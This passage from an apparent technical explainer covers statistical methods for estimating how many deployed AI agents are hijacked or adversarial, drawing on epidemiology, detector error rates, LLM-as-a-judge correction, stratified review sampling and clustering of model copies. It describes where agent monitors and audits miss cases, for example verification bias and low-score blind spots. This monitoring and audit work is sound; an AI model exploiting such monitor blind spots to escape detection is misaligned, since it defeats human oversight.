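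*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) later computed intervals in several ways using only the manufacturer's 371 negative samples, and all but one of the intervals included zero.

By the end of April, Bendavid and colleagues had issued a revision with 3,324 negative samples from 13 validation studies. The false-positive rate was still about 0.5%, now with an interval of 0.3% to 0.8%. The revised prevalence estimate was 1.2% unweighted (0.7% to 1.8%) and 2.8% weighted (1.3% to 4.7%). The final paper, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), kept both estimates, with a slightly narrower interval for the weighted one.

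### Gelman and Carpenter's reanalysis

The larger validation sample appeared to solve the problem, but this assumed that the test had the same false-positive rate in all 13 studies and in the survey. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) dropped that assumption in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*.

They began with a simple model of the original data. It treats prevalence, sensitivity and the false-positive rate as unknown, and starts with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible for each, which rules out a negative prevalence. It then estimates which combinations of the three fit the 50 positives among 3,330 participants, the two errors in 401 negative samples and the 103 correct results in 122 positive samples. The 95% interval for prevalence was 0% to 1.8%, so the original data did not provide strong evidence of substantial prevalence.

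The analysis of the revised data used a hierarchical model, in which each validation study has its own error rates, drawn from a common distribution. The survey's error rates are drawn from the same distribution, so how much they can differ from the average depends on how much the studies' error rates differ from one another.

With weak assumptions about that variation, the interval for prevalence was 0% to 16%. The upper limit was far above the 1.5% of people who tested positive because only three studies had measured sensitivity, so the model still allowed for the test having missed nearly all infections in this survey. Gelman and Carpenter considered this unrealistic and assumed less variation between laboratories, which gave an interval of 0.1% to 2.1%.

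Gelman and Carpenter acknowledge that the answer depends on the analysts' assumptions, but say pooling the studies also assumes that the error rates don't vary at all. They also cite an analysis by Fithian, who used no Bayesian priors and found that the validation studies disagreed too much for the test to have had a single false-positive rate. When Fithian's analysis allowed the rate to vary, the survey no longer ruled out zero infections.

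This reanalysis found that the data were compatible with both a prevalence near zero and the Stanford team's original claims. The survey was therefore inconclusive, even though its flagged share was three times the estimated false-positive rate. In the example of a million agents, the flagged share is only 1.009 times the false-positive rate.

### When error rates don't transfer

The Rogan–Gladen correction requires a researcher to know the detector's error rates, and those rates must be the same in the population as in the validation set.

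The rates may be uncertain because validation samples are small, and also because the reference standard contains errors. If human reviewers mislabel one harmless agent in 1,000 as adversarial, they would report about 1,100 adversarial agents in a population of one million that has only 100. The detector can also influence reviewers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended items were in a catalog, and validated the model's verdicts against human labels. The labelers could see those verdicts, which pulled their answers toward the model's, according to the paper. This would make the model's measured error rates too low.

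Error rates also change with the mix of cases, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that tests mostly misclassify people near the borderline of a disease. A hospital sample of very sick patients and healthy volunteers has few such people, so a test looks more accurate there than in a general practice.

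They give the hypothetical example of a doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection. One study compared 40 patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 from an orthopedic clinic, and found a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. A second study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 8%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have an infection, a positive result is correct 78% of the time at the first study's rates, but only 50% at the second's.

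The same mistake can make a prevalence estimate far too high. Suppose the second study's rates are the true ones, but a researcher uses the first study's rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula. If the true prevalence is 10%, the estimate is 12%, which is tolerable because the missed cases offset many of the extra false positives. If the true prevalence is 1%, the estimate is 6%, because there are too few missed cases to offset many of the extra false positives.

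Usher-Smith and colleagues expect a test developed where a disease is common to have lower sensitivity and a lower false-positive rate when it is used where the disease is rare. But they cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, only about a third of which found a significant link between prevalence and the error rates.

With AI agents, the false-positive rate can easily rise instead, because real runs often involve unfamiliar tools. AlignmentCheck with Claude had a false-positive rate of 3.8% on one benchmark and 31.3% on another. If a researcher validated it on the first benchmark and applied it to agents like those in the second, and none of the runs were hijacked, the researcher would still estimate that about a third were.

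Measuring the false-positive rate on cases drawn from the population being studied avoids much of this. If harmless agents that send email cause more false alerts than those that write code, the researcher can also correct each group separately and then combine the results, as Edwards and colleagues recommend when errors differ between groups. Sensitivity is harder to measure in the same population because adversarial cases are so rare, and it can fall when attackers respond to the detector.

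### Adjusted counting and label shift

Machine learning researchers call this problem quantification learning. The goal is to estimate the share of cases in each class rather than to label each case correctly. The simplest method, "classify and count", uses the share of cases flagged by a classifier as the estimate. "Adjusted counting" subtracts the false-positive rate from that share and divides the result by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is the Rogan–Gladen correction.

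Label-shift correction extends this to several categories. Label shift means that the share of each category changes while the cases within it stay the same. For example, scams might double as a share of posts without looking any different. The researcher first measures how often the detector assigns posts of each true category to each label. These rates give one equation for each label, and solving the equations together gives the true shares. With two categories, the solution is again Rogan–Gladen.

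These methods are useful for rare behavior because the validation set can contain as many adversarial cases as the researcher can find. A set that is half attacks and half harmless runs can still give valid error rates for a population in which one run in 10,000 is an attack. The methods don't reduce uncertainty in the false-positive rate, and the error rates no longer apply if the nature of the attacks or harmless runs changes.

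### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of the population. The average difference between their labels and the detector's alerts in the sample is then used to correct the detector's flagged share in the whole population. In the running example, a random sample of 100,000 agents would contain about 10 adversarial agents and 1,009 alerts. The detector therefore overstates the share by 0.999 percentage points in the sample, and subtracting this from the population's flagged share of 1.009% leaves 0.01%.

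The error rates are measured in the population of interest, so they don't have to transfer from a benchmark. This removes the bias from spectrum effects, but the estimate can still be very imprecise.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the detector contributes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as:

estimate = adversarial share in the labeled sample + λ × (flagged share in the population − flagged share in the sample)

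The original method sets λ to 1, and setting it to 0 would ignore the detector. PPI++ uses the value that minimizes the variance. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that PPI++ is more precise than Rogan–Gladen, especially when the detector is poor.

Whether these methods improve on human review alone depends on prevalence. The next table shows each method's variance divided by the variance from human review of the same number of randomly chosen cases without the detector. A value below 1 means the detector helps. The figures are for a sensitivity of 90%, a false-positive rate of 1% and an unlimited number of unlabeled cases.

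| Prevalence | Rogan–Gladen | Original prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.58 |
| 0.1% | 13 | 10 | 0.93 |
| 0.01% | 125 | 99 | 0.99 |

At a prevalence of 10%, the detector cuts the variance by at least three-quarters. At 0.01%, Rogan–Gladen has 125 times the variance of plain human review, and PPI++ avoids this only by giving the detector almost no weight (λ is about 0.009). Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when the corrected detector beats human review, which this detector meets only when prevalence is above about 1.4%.

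Reviewing random cases is also very slow at this prevalence, so a detector can be more useful for rare behavior if reviewers use it to help choose cases.

The labels must also come from the right population. Lee and colleagues compare the methods when the true share differs between the labeled set and the population. In their simulation, prediction-powered inference became biased and Rogan–Gladen did not. The effect is much larger with rare behavior. Suppose half the labeled cases are adversarial, while the population still has 100 adversarial agents in a million:

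| Method | What it takes from the labeled set | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---:|
| Flagged share | Nothing | 1.0% |
| Original prediction-powered inference | Average gap between labels and alerts | 5.5% |
| Conditional calibration | Share of adversarial cases among flagged and unflagged cases | 10.1% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and false-positive rate | 0.01% |

Conditional calibration fails because precision and the share of missed cases both depend on prevalence. A team with a benchmark full of attacks should therefore use Rogan–Gladen, if the error rates transfer and the false-positive rate is known precisely enough. A team with a random sample of its own transcripts should use PPI++.

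### Correcting rates from language-model judges

Machine learning researchers call the use of a language model as a detector "LLM-as-a-judge". Lee and colleagues argue that researchers should replace the raw share of positive answers with the Rogan–Gladen estimate and an interval that includes uncertainty about the judge's error rates. They tested this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots, and 95% to 99% of the intervals contained the true win rate.

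Those intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which may be acceptable for a win rate near 50% but not for a behavior that affects 0.01% of agents. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined had error rates low enough to beat human review with the same number of labels, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

The correction matters most when the raw rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%. With these error rates, the formula leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged but lowers 5% to 2.1%. For any raw rate below 3.2%, the corrected estimate would be negative.

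This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, where the correction gave plausible rates of 44% to 65% for Amazon products. For the film catalog MovieLens, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper kept the raw rates as its main result, which was reasonable with so few labels. Fiedler cites work in epidemiology showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than an uncorrected one. In the example of a million agents, the corrected estimate has the larger average error when there are fewer than about 125 verified harmless cases.

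A judge that misses most cases creates a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checked deployed agents carrying out transactions for customers, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper argues that a judge's rate of 0% gives no information about the true rate without independent human data. This is correct for any team that has not measured sensitivity on the same unit it is counting, but goes a little too far if that sensitivity is known. If a judge caught 20% of individual cases, for example, no alerts in 10,000 cases would put the true rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. The paper's figure can't be used in this calculation because it is the share of patterns caught, not the share of cases, and a judge that never recognizes a common pattern could miss nearly every case.

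Comparisons between models are even less reliable. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, a researcher can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. This reduces the labeling needed but assumes that the error rates are the same for every model. Fiedler tested this assumption by having language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. One comparison that used shared error rates ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

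Rare behavior makes this worse. Suppose two companies each run a million agents, 100 of them adversarial, and a researcher assumes a false-positive rate of 1% for both. If the second company's agents use unfamiliar tools and the actual false-positive rate there is 1.1%, the estimates are 100 and 1,223. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before relying on shared ones. But even testing the judge on 10,000 harmless agents from each company would leave a margin of error of more than 2,000 adversarial agents.

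## Sampling a known population for rare cases

Human review of a random sample avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require knowing a detector's error rates. It requires a sampling frame, a list of every agent, skill or transcript in the population. A company has such a list for its own transcripts and a marketplace has one for its skills, so the remaining difficulty is how much reviewers have to read.

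### Simple random sampling

In a simple random sample, every agent on the list has the same chance of selection. If one agent in 10,000 is adversarial, reviewers find one case per 10,000 reviews on average, so finding ten takes about 100,000 reviews. At five minutes each, that is about four years of work for one person. The estimate is still imprecise, because ten cases in 100,000 reviews give a 95% interval of about 0.005% to 0.018%.

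*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives a formula for the number of animals needed to estimate prevalence with a chosen precision. In one example, a vet expects 15% of cattle to have antibodies to brucellosis, a bacterial disease. Estimating that share to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes 545 animals. If 100 of a million agents are adversarial, the same formula shows that estimating their share with the same precision and confidence requires reviewing about 490,000 agents.

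Reviewers must also be very accurate. If they wrongly label one harmless agent in 1,000 as adversarial, 100,000 reviews produce about 100 false cases alongside the ten real ones. A second person should therefore check every agent labeled adversarial, which takes little time because there are only about 110.

### The rule of three

A team that reviews far fewer agents will often find no cases, but this still puts an upper limit on prevalence. If the prevalence is p, the chance that n random draws are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

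(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. After 30,000 reviews without a case, prevalence is below 0.01% with 95% confidence. The 2.1% limit on missed threats in the skill scan by Pandey and colleagues is 3/n with n = 140.

The statistician James Hanley popularized this "rule of three" in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* as a reminder that a complication rate of zero doesn't mean an operation is safe. They advised using it only for samples larger than 30.

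The limit is higher if reviewers miss cases. With sensitivity s, a random draw leads to a detected case with probability p × s, so the limit becomes 3/(n × s). Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used this reasoning in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* to plan an audit of tests for AI agents, looking for flaws such as answers that an agent could look up. To conclude that under 5% of transcripts have a flaw, a team has to find none in 59 transcripts if its reviewers never miss a flaw, or none in 119 if they miss half. For a limit of 0.01%, the numbers are about 30,000 and 60,000.

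A scanner's sensitivity is often uncertain too. Mohl and colleagues estimated that one scanner they tested caught 17% of tool failures, with a 95% interval of 0% to 46%. At 17% sensitivity, establishing the 5% upper limit on prevalence requires 351 transcripts without an alert, but at 0% no number of transcripts would be enough.

When reviewers do find cases, the researcher can use an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. For a 95% interval, the upper limit is the prevalence at which the chance of finding that few cases or fewer is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the prevalence at which the chance of finding that many or more is 2.5%. One case in 10,000 reviews gives an interval of 0.00025% to 0.056%. The common approximation based on the normal distribution gives −0.01% to 0.03%, and after zero cases it gives an interval of zero width. The exact two-sided interval has an upper limit of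 about 3.7/n after zero cases, rather than 3/n, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using an upper limit as a cautious estimate can cause problems in later calculations. Suppose a company has 30 products with equally many agents, reviews 1,000 agents from each and finds no cases. The upper limit on prevalence is 0.3% for each product, but the 30,000 reviews together give an overall limit of 0.01%. If the company budgets for 0.3% everywhere, it is preparing for 30 times as many cases as the combined sample allows. The paper recommends a Bayesian analysis that includes whatever else is known about the event.

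### Two-phase sampling

A detector can reduce the amount of review needed even if nobody knows its error rates. In two-phase sampling, the researcher runs the detector on the whole population, and reviewers then check a random sample of the flagged agents and a random sample of the unflagged ones. They check a larger fraction of the flagged agents because cases are more common among them.

Each reviewed agent has an inclusion weight, which is the number of agents it stands for. This is the size of its group divided by the number reviewed. In the example of a million agents, reviewers might read 500 of the flagged agents and 5,000 of the others:

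| | Agents | Reviewed | Inclusion weight | Cases found | Estimated cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 10,089 | 500 | 20.2 | 4 | 81 |
| Not flagged | 989,911 | 5,000 | 198 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the cases found, here 4 × 20.2 ≈ 81 agents. Finding four cases is typical, because 90 of the flagged agents are adversarial and reviewers read about one in 20.

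The detector missed ten adversarial agents. Reviewers read only one in 198 of the unflagged agents, so they will usually miss all ten too. In about one sample in 20, they would find one of the ten, which would add 198 agents to the estimate and raise it from 81 to 279. The estimate is right on average across many samples, because these occasional overestimates balance the underestimates from samples that miss all ten.

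Even with no cases among the 5,000, there could still be up to about 594 adversarial agents (3/5,000 of 989,911), more than seven times the estimate. To lower this limit to 100, reviewers would have to check about 29,700 unflagged agents without finding a case.

A poor detector makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people make the final decisions, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out in proposing this kind of sampling for online platforms. The detector's 1% false-positive rate, which was a serious problem for the Rogan–Gladen correction, doesn't appear in the calculation.

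Leaving out the weights can greatly change the result. Mohl and colleagues aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. Reviewers confirmed 20 cases of one type of flaw, unclear instructions about the answer's format, and the GPT-5.4 scanner had flagged 14 of them. The unweighted sensitivity was therefore 70%, but the weighted sensitivity was 25%, with an interval of 13% to 51%, because each unflagged transcript in the sample represented many more transcripts than each flagged one. Even 25% may be too high, because the reviewers could see the scanner's verdicts.

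If the detector flags few enough cases, reviewers can check all of them. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) did this with 84 outputs from each of two models. Reviewers read every output that an automatic scorer had flagged, plus the 15 that came closest to being flagged, and gave each a weight of 1. For one model this left 61 outputs. Reviewers read a random 20 of them and gave each a weight of 3.05. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a similar design to count crashes involving pregnant women in police reports. A keyword search flagged a fraction of a percent of the reports. A model then answered eight questions about each flagged report and one question about each report in a random tenth of the rest, so each case found among the unflagged reports added only ten to the count. Researchers have also used a stratified sample to audit the scanners on ClawHub.

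Some designs review only the cases that a detector flags. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023), which describes how Waymo estimates the rate of certain driving events, takes this approach and assumes for simplicity that the detector misses nothing. In the example of a million agents, this would lead to an estimate of about 90 adversarial agents instead of 100, a small error. If the detector caught only 20% of adversarial agents, the estimate would be about 20, and the reviewed cases would not show that it was too low.

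### How to divide the reviews

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of reviews. It assigns reviews to each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation within it, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no property with prevalence p in that group. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (Singh, 2026) derives the same rule for estimating a forecasting model's errors when one class is rare.

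Among the flagged agents, prevalence is 0.89% and the standard deviation is 0.094. Among the unflagged agents, prevalence is 0.001% and the standard deviation is 0.0032. Multiplying by group size gives 949 for the flagged agents and 3,146 for the others, so about 23% of the reviews should go to flagged agents. The table compares four ways of using 5,500 reviews:

| Flagged agents reviewed | Unflagged agents reviewed | Standard error of the estimated count |
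|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,274 | 4,226 | 54 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 61 |
| About 55 (simple random sample) | About 5,445 | 134 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 141 |

A simple random sample would need more than 26,000 reviews to match the original split, which is nearly as good as the optimal one. But a team that spends most of its time on alerts, as security teams usually do, gets a less precise estimate than one that ignores the detector. If the team reviews only 500 unflagged agents, a single case among them would add 1,980 cases to the estimate.

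*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* advises taking few samples from groups with very low prevalence, which is good advice when the groups are of similar size. Here the unflagged group is 98 times as large as the flagged one, so even a tiny error in its estimated prevalence matters to the overall estimate.

Neyman allocation also depends on the prevalence in each group, which the researcher is trying to estimate. A small pilot sample of the unflagged agents will probably contain no cases, and using that zero in the formula would assign them no reviews. Planning for a plausible number of missed cases is safer. If the detector had missed 50 agents rather than 10, the optimal share of reviews for flagged agents would fall to about 12%.

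### Sampling in proportion to a score

Dividing agents into flagged and unflagged ignores the differences within each group. If the detector gives every agent a score, the researcher can instead make each agent's chance of selection proportional to its score. The researcher then weights each case found by one divided by its chance of selection.

Pinterest has used this method daily for more than a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Each item's sampling weight is its views that day times the sum of its risk score and a small constant. A language model labels the sampled items, and Pinterest then divides each result by the item's chance of selection. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential,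 but the paper includes a simulation of the method.

The estimate can go badly wrong when an adversarial agent has a score near zero. Suppose a researcher draws 5,500 of the million agents in proportion to scores that average 0.02. An adversarial agent with a score of 0.9 has about a one in four chance of selection and a weight of 4. One with a score of 0.0001 has a weight of more than 36,000. The sample will almost always miss it, which makes the estimate slightly too low, but if the sample includes it, the estimate will be hundreds of times too high. An adversarial agent with a score of exactly zero can never enter the sample, which biases the estimate in a way that no weighting can correct.

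Adding a constant to every score reduces the largest weights. With 0.01 added, the weight of the low-scoring agent falls from 36,000 to 540, while that of the high-scoring agent rises only from 4 to 6. Dobi and colleagues recommend a much smaller constant, below the lowest score the detector gives. This ensures that every item can be selected but hardly reduces the largest weights, so they also check whether a few heavily weighted cases dominate an estimate. When an alert suggests that prevalence has changed, experts review the most influential cases before Pinterest accepts the change as real.

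A language model's labeling errors can also distort the estimate. Dobi and colleagues start correcting for them when the model's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. For a behavior that affects 0.01% of agents, that threshold is 0.001%, and showing that a model's false-positive rate is below it would take about 300,000 verified harmless cases. Having people confirm every case the model flags takes far less work.

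Methods that are good at finding cases may be useless for estimating how common they are. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that looks for actions more common in one group of agents than in others. In one test, 1.1% of the actions showed the target behavior. The tool found one on its fourth pick, while random sampling needed 91 picks. But the tool doesn't give each action a known chance of selection, so the cases it finds have no inclusion weights, and one case in four picks doesn't mean that prevalence is 25%. Singh similarly notes that choosing the most representative case from each cluster by a fixed rule doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate.

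### Pooled testing

Laboratories can often save work by mixing samples from several people or animals and testing the mixture once. If the test is negative, everyone in the pool is probably uninfected. When infections are independent, a pool of k samples is positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so the researcher can calculate prevalence from the share of positive pools:

prevalence = 1 − (1 − share of positive pools)^(1/k)

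If 0.01% of people are infected, about 1% of pools of 100 people will test positive. Testing 1,000 such pools covers 100,000 people with a hundredth of the tests that individual testing would need, and produces about ten positives. To find the infected people as well, the laboratory retests everyone in the positive pools. For a population of a million, both rounds together take about 20,000 tests.

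These savings require that testing a pool costs about as much as testing one sample, and that the test can still detect one infected sample mixed with 99 others. Stevenson's guide to sample sizes therefore requires the test's sensitivity and specificity for pools, not for single samples.

Pooling transcripts usually saves reviewers little time, since reading 100 of them takes about 100 times as long as reading one. Putting many transcripts into one prompt for a language model doesn't help much either, because the cost still grows with the length of the text and the model may miss a single bad action in a very long prompt. If the detector instead checks each transcript separately and flags the pool when any of them triggers an alert, false alerts accumulate, just as they do over an agent's week of transcripts.

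Pooling could work where one record covers many agents. If 100 agents reach the internet through the same gateway, a company can check once whether that gateway has contacted a known malicious address, and look at individual agents only if it has. One review of a skill also covers every agent with an identical copy. However, the formula for prevalence assumes that cases are spread independently across pools, and agents that share a gateway or a skill may well be hijacked together.

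### Surveys for freedom from disease

Sometimes the question is only whether prevalence exceeds some threshold, as when countries that export cattle have to show that their herds are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, explain that absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Veterinary epidemiologists instead choose a "design prevalence", a low level that the disease would reach or exceed if it were present. They then test a sample of animals. If none are infected, and that result would be very unlikely at or above the design prevalence, they reject the hypothesis that prevalence is that high.

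The European Food Safety Authority planned such a survey in its *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, which covers a viral disease of cattle. It chose a design prevalence of 3.5% of herds, a test sensitivity of 80% and a confidence level of 95%, which together require 106 herds in each country. The rule of three gives nearly the same number, 3/(0.035 × 0.8) = 107. An early field study in Bulgaria had estimated the sensitivity at only 59%, which would require 144 herds in each country.

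With this approach, a regulator who wants to know whether fewer than one agent in 10,000 is adversarial needs about 30,000 reviews without a case. Estimating the same prevalence to within a fifth would take 490,000. The regulator has to set the threshold, the definition of a case, the population and the period in advance. Otherwise a company could review as many agents as it liked and then announce the threshold it had met.

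A small population requires fewer reviews because each one covers a larger share of it. *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve* uses a method by Cameron and Baldock (1998) that accounts for population size, false positives and false negatives. With perfect tests, ruling out ten or more adversarial agents among 1,000 takes 258 reviews, compared with 299 for the same 1% threshold in a very large population. Ruling out even one among 1,000 takes 950 reviews.

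*Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* points out that finding a case in a survey doesn't show that prevalence is above the threshold. One adversarial agent in 30,000 gives an estimate of 0.003%, below the regulator's threshold of 0.01%. But that one case raises the 95% upper limit to 0.016%, so the survey no longer shows that prevalence is below the threshold. A survey that finds one case would need about 47,000 reviews to show that.

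These calculations also assume that false positives never count as cases. Meletis and colleagues consider this reasonable where a disease is rare or absent, because vets investigate every positive until they have confirmed or refuted it. Without such follow-up, the survey has to tolerate some positives. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* allows up to 14 in a survey of 500 people meant to show that fewer than 1% have tapeworms. If the test produces fewer false positives than the researchers assumed, this allowance is too generous, and they could wrongly declare a region free of the parasite. For AI agents, no allowance would work with a false-positive rate of 1%, because chance variation in the number of false alerts would hide the few true ones.

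When a survey finds no positives, the probability that the population is free of disease depends on the survey's confidence level and on how likely the disease was beforehand. A 95% confidence level is therefore not the same as a 95% probability of freedom from disease. Suppose a survey has a 95% chance of detecting a disease if it is present. If the disease was as likely to be present as absent, a survey with no positives leaves a 5% chance that it is present. If there was a 90% chance that it was present, the same result leaves a 31% chance.

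Vets can reduce the number of tests by concentrating on animals at higher risk, and the same approach can be applied to agents. If a tenth of agents read email from strangers and are ten times as likely to be hijacked as the others, an overall prevalence of 0.01% would mean about 0.053% in the high-risk group. Finding no cases in 5,700 reviews of that group would then be as informative as finding none in 30,000 reviews across the whole population. This saving depends on the assumed tenfold risk. If both groups are equally at risk, the 5,700 reviews only show that prevalence is below 0.053%.

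### Verification bias

Companies that look for fraud rarely investigate a random sample. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) explains that examining every record closely costs too much, so investigators concentrate on those with the highest suspicion scores. Companies record unnoticed fraudulent transactions as legitimate and typically don't know how many there are.

The investigators' labels therefore can't give the fraud rate. Epidemiologists use the term verification bias when whether a case gets a definitive check depends on the result of an earlier test. In the example of a million agents, a team that reviews only the 10,089 alerts finds 90 adversarial agents and records the other 999,910 agents as harmless. When the team tests the detector against these records, its sensitivity appears to be 100%, because every known case came from an alert. It would still appear to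 be 100% if the detector had caught only 20 of the 100 adversarial agents. A new detector trained on these records would learn to classify the missed agents as harmless.

Earlier filters can distort the data in the same way. Bolton and Hand cite a credit card database in which a conventional fraud detector had lowered the share of fraudulent transactions from 0.2% to 0.1%. A researcher who received only the remaining transactions would find half the original rate.

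The bias is smaller when victims notice the harm themselves. Credit card fraud tends to be discovered fairly quickly, while money laundering may go unidentified for years. Owners are likely to notice if a hijacked agent empties their account, but they may never find out that it copied their files. Counts based on complaints would therefore make theft look more common relative to spying than it is. Dobi and colleagues found that user reports at Pinterest correlate only weakly with measured prevalence. Some users were looking for the content that breaks the rules, so they don't report it.

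Reviewing a random sample of unflagged agents corrects the bias, which is why tax authorities audit some returns at random. Even a small sample can be useful. A company that reviews 500 randomly chosen unflagged agents a month will have reviewed 6,000 after a year. If it finds no adversarial behavior and its agents have stayed much the same, it can conclude that at most about 0.05% of the unflagged agents, or 495, are adversarial ones the detector missed.

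## Copies and campaigns: why agents are not independent cases

The rule of three multiplies probabilities across agents, which is correct only if their results are independent, meaning that one agent's result gives no information about another's.

AI agents are often not independent cases. Many are copies of one model and tend to make the same choice in the same situation. One operator may run hundreds of agents with the same prompt and skills, so an attacker who hijacks one can probably hijack the others. Agents also influence one another. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of interactions on Moltbook, includes three agents in one community whose comments drew further comments from other agents 97% of the time. Some of the posts they commented on would have attracted more comments anyway, so the figure probably overstates their influence.

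### Intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

Teaching notes from Carnegie Mellon University use married couples as an example. Suppose a researcher wants to know the share of people over 65, and every husband is the same age as his wife. Asking both spouses in n couples gives 2n answers but only as much information as n independent ones.

Statisticians call each couple a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. It is 1 if members of a cluster are always the same and 0 if they are no more alike than members of different clusters. For rare behavior, ρ is roughly the probability that a second agent from a cluster is adversarial, given that the first is.

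The design effect is the factor by which clustering raises the variance of an estimate above that of independent draws. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter in a United Nations handbook on household surveys, give the formula for a sample with m members from each cluster:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of agents reviewed divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise estimate.

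Suppose reviewers check 30,000 agents, in 300 groups of 100, and find no adversarial behavior. If the within-group correlation ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 30,000 agents provide about as much information as 594 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on prevalence of about 0.5%, instead of the 0.01% it would give if all the agents were independent.

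Counting groups gives the same answer. Finding no adversarial agents in 300 groups shows that fewer than 1% of groups are affected. If half the agents in an affected group are adversarial, then fewer than 0.5% of all agents are. Other patterns with the same ρ give lower limits, so 0.5% is a conservative limit.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper limit on prevalence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
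| 0 | 1 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 15,075 | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 6.0 | 5,042 | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 594 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 1% |

In the last row, the effective sample size equals the number of groups. PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect*, a tutorial on survey design, explains that with perfect correlation, the first observation from a site determines all the others.

Reviewing more agents from the same groups hardly helps. With ρ at 0.5, checking 1,000 agents instead of 100 from each of the 300 groups would raise the effective sample size only from 594 to 599. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 1.5 million reviews with 100 agents per group, but only 30,000 if each agent came from a different group.

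Clustering doesn't affect every estimate. If reviewers draw 30,000 agents at random from a complete list of a million and find no cases, the 0.01% limit holds for that list and that period, no matter how the cases are clustered. The design effect matters when reviewers select whole groups, or when they use the result to predict the behavior of other agents or of the same agents next month.

### How similar copies are

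In household surveys, ρ is usually small. According to Kalton and colleagues, it is near zero for age and sex and 0.03 to 0.05 for some other variables. It can be high for something like access to a clinic, because either everyone in a village has it or no one does.

Copies of a language model are much more alike. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median ρ was 0.74, and individual models ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. At the median ρ, five runs give about as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

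Treating all 495 runs as independent would give an interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for performance on the same 99 problems. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard were too close to rank.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested web-search agents, mostly with 64 runs per question. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, ρ ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on easier ones. GPT-5 had the higher ρ at every level of difficulty. Runs of more capable agents may therefore be more correlated, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

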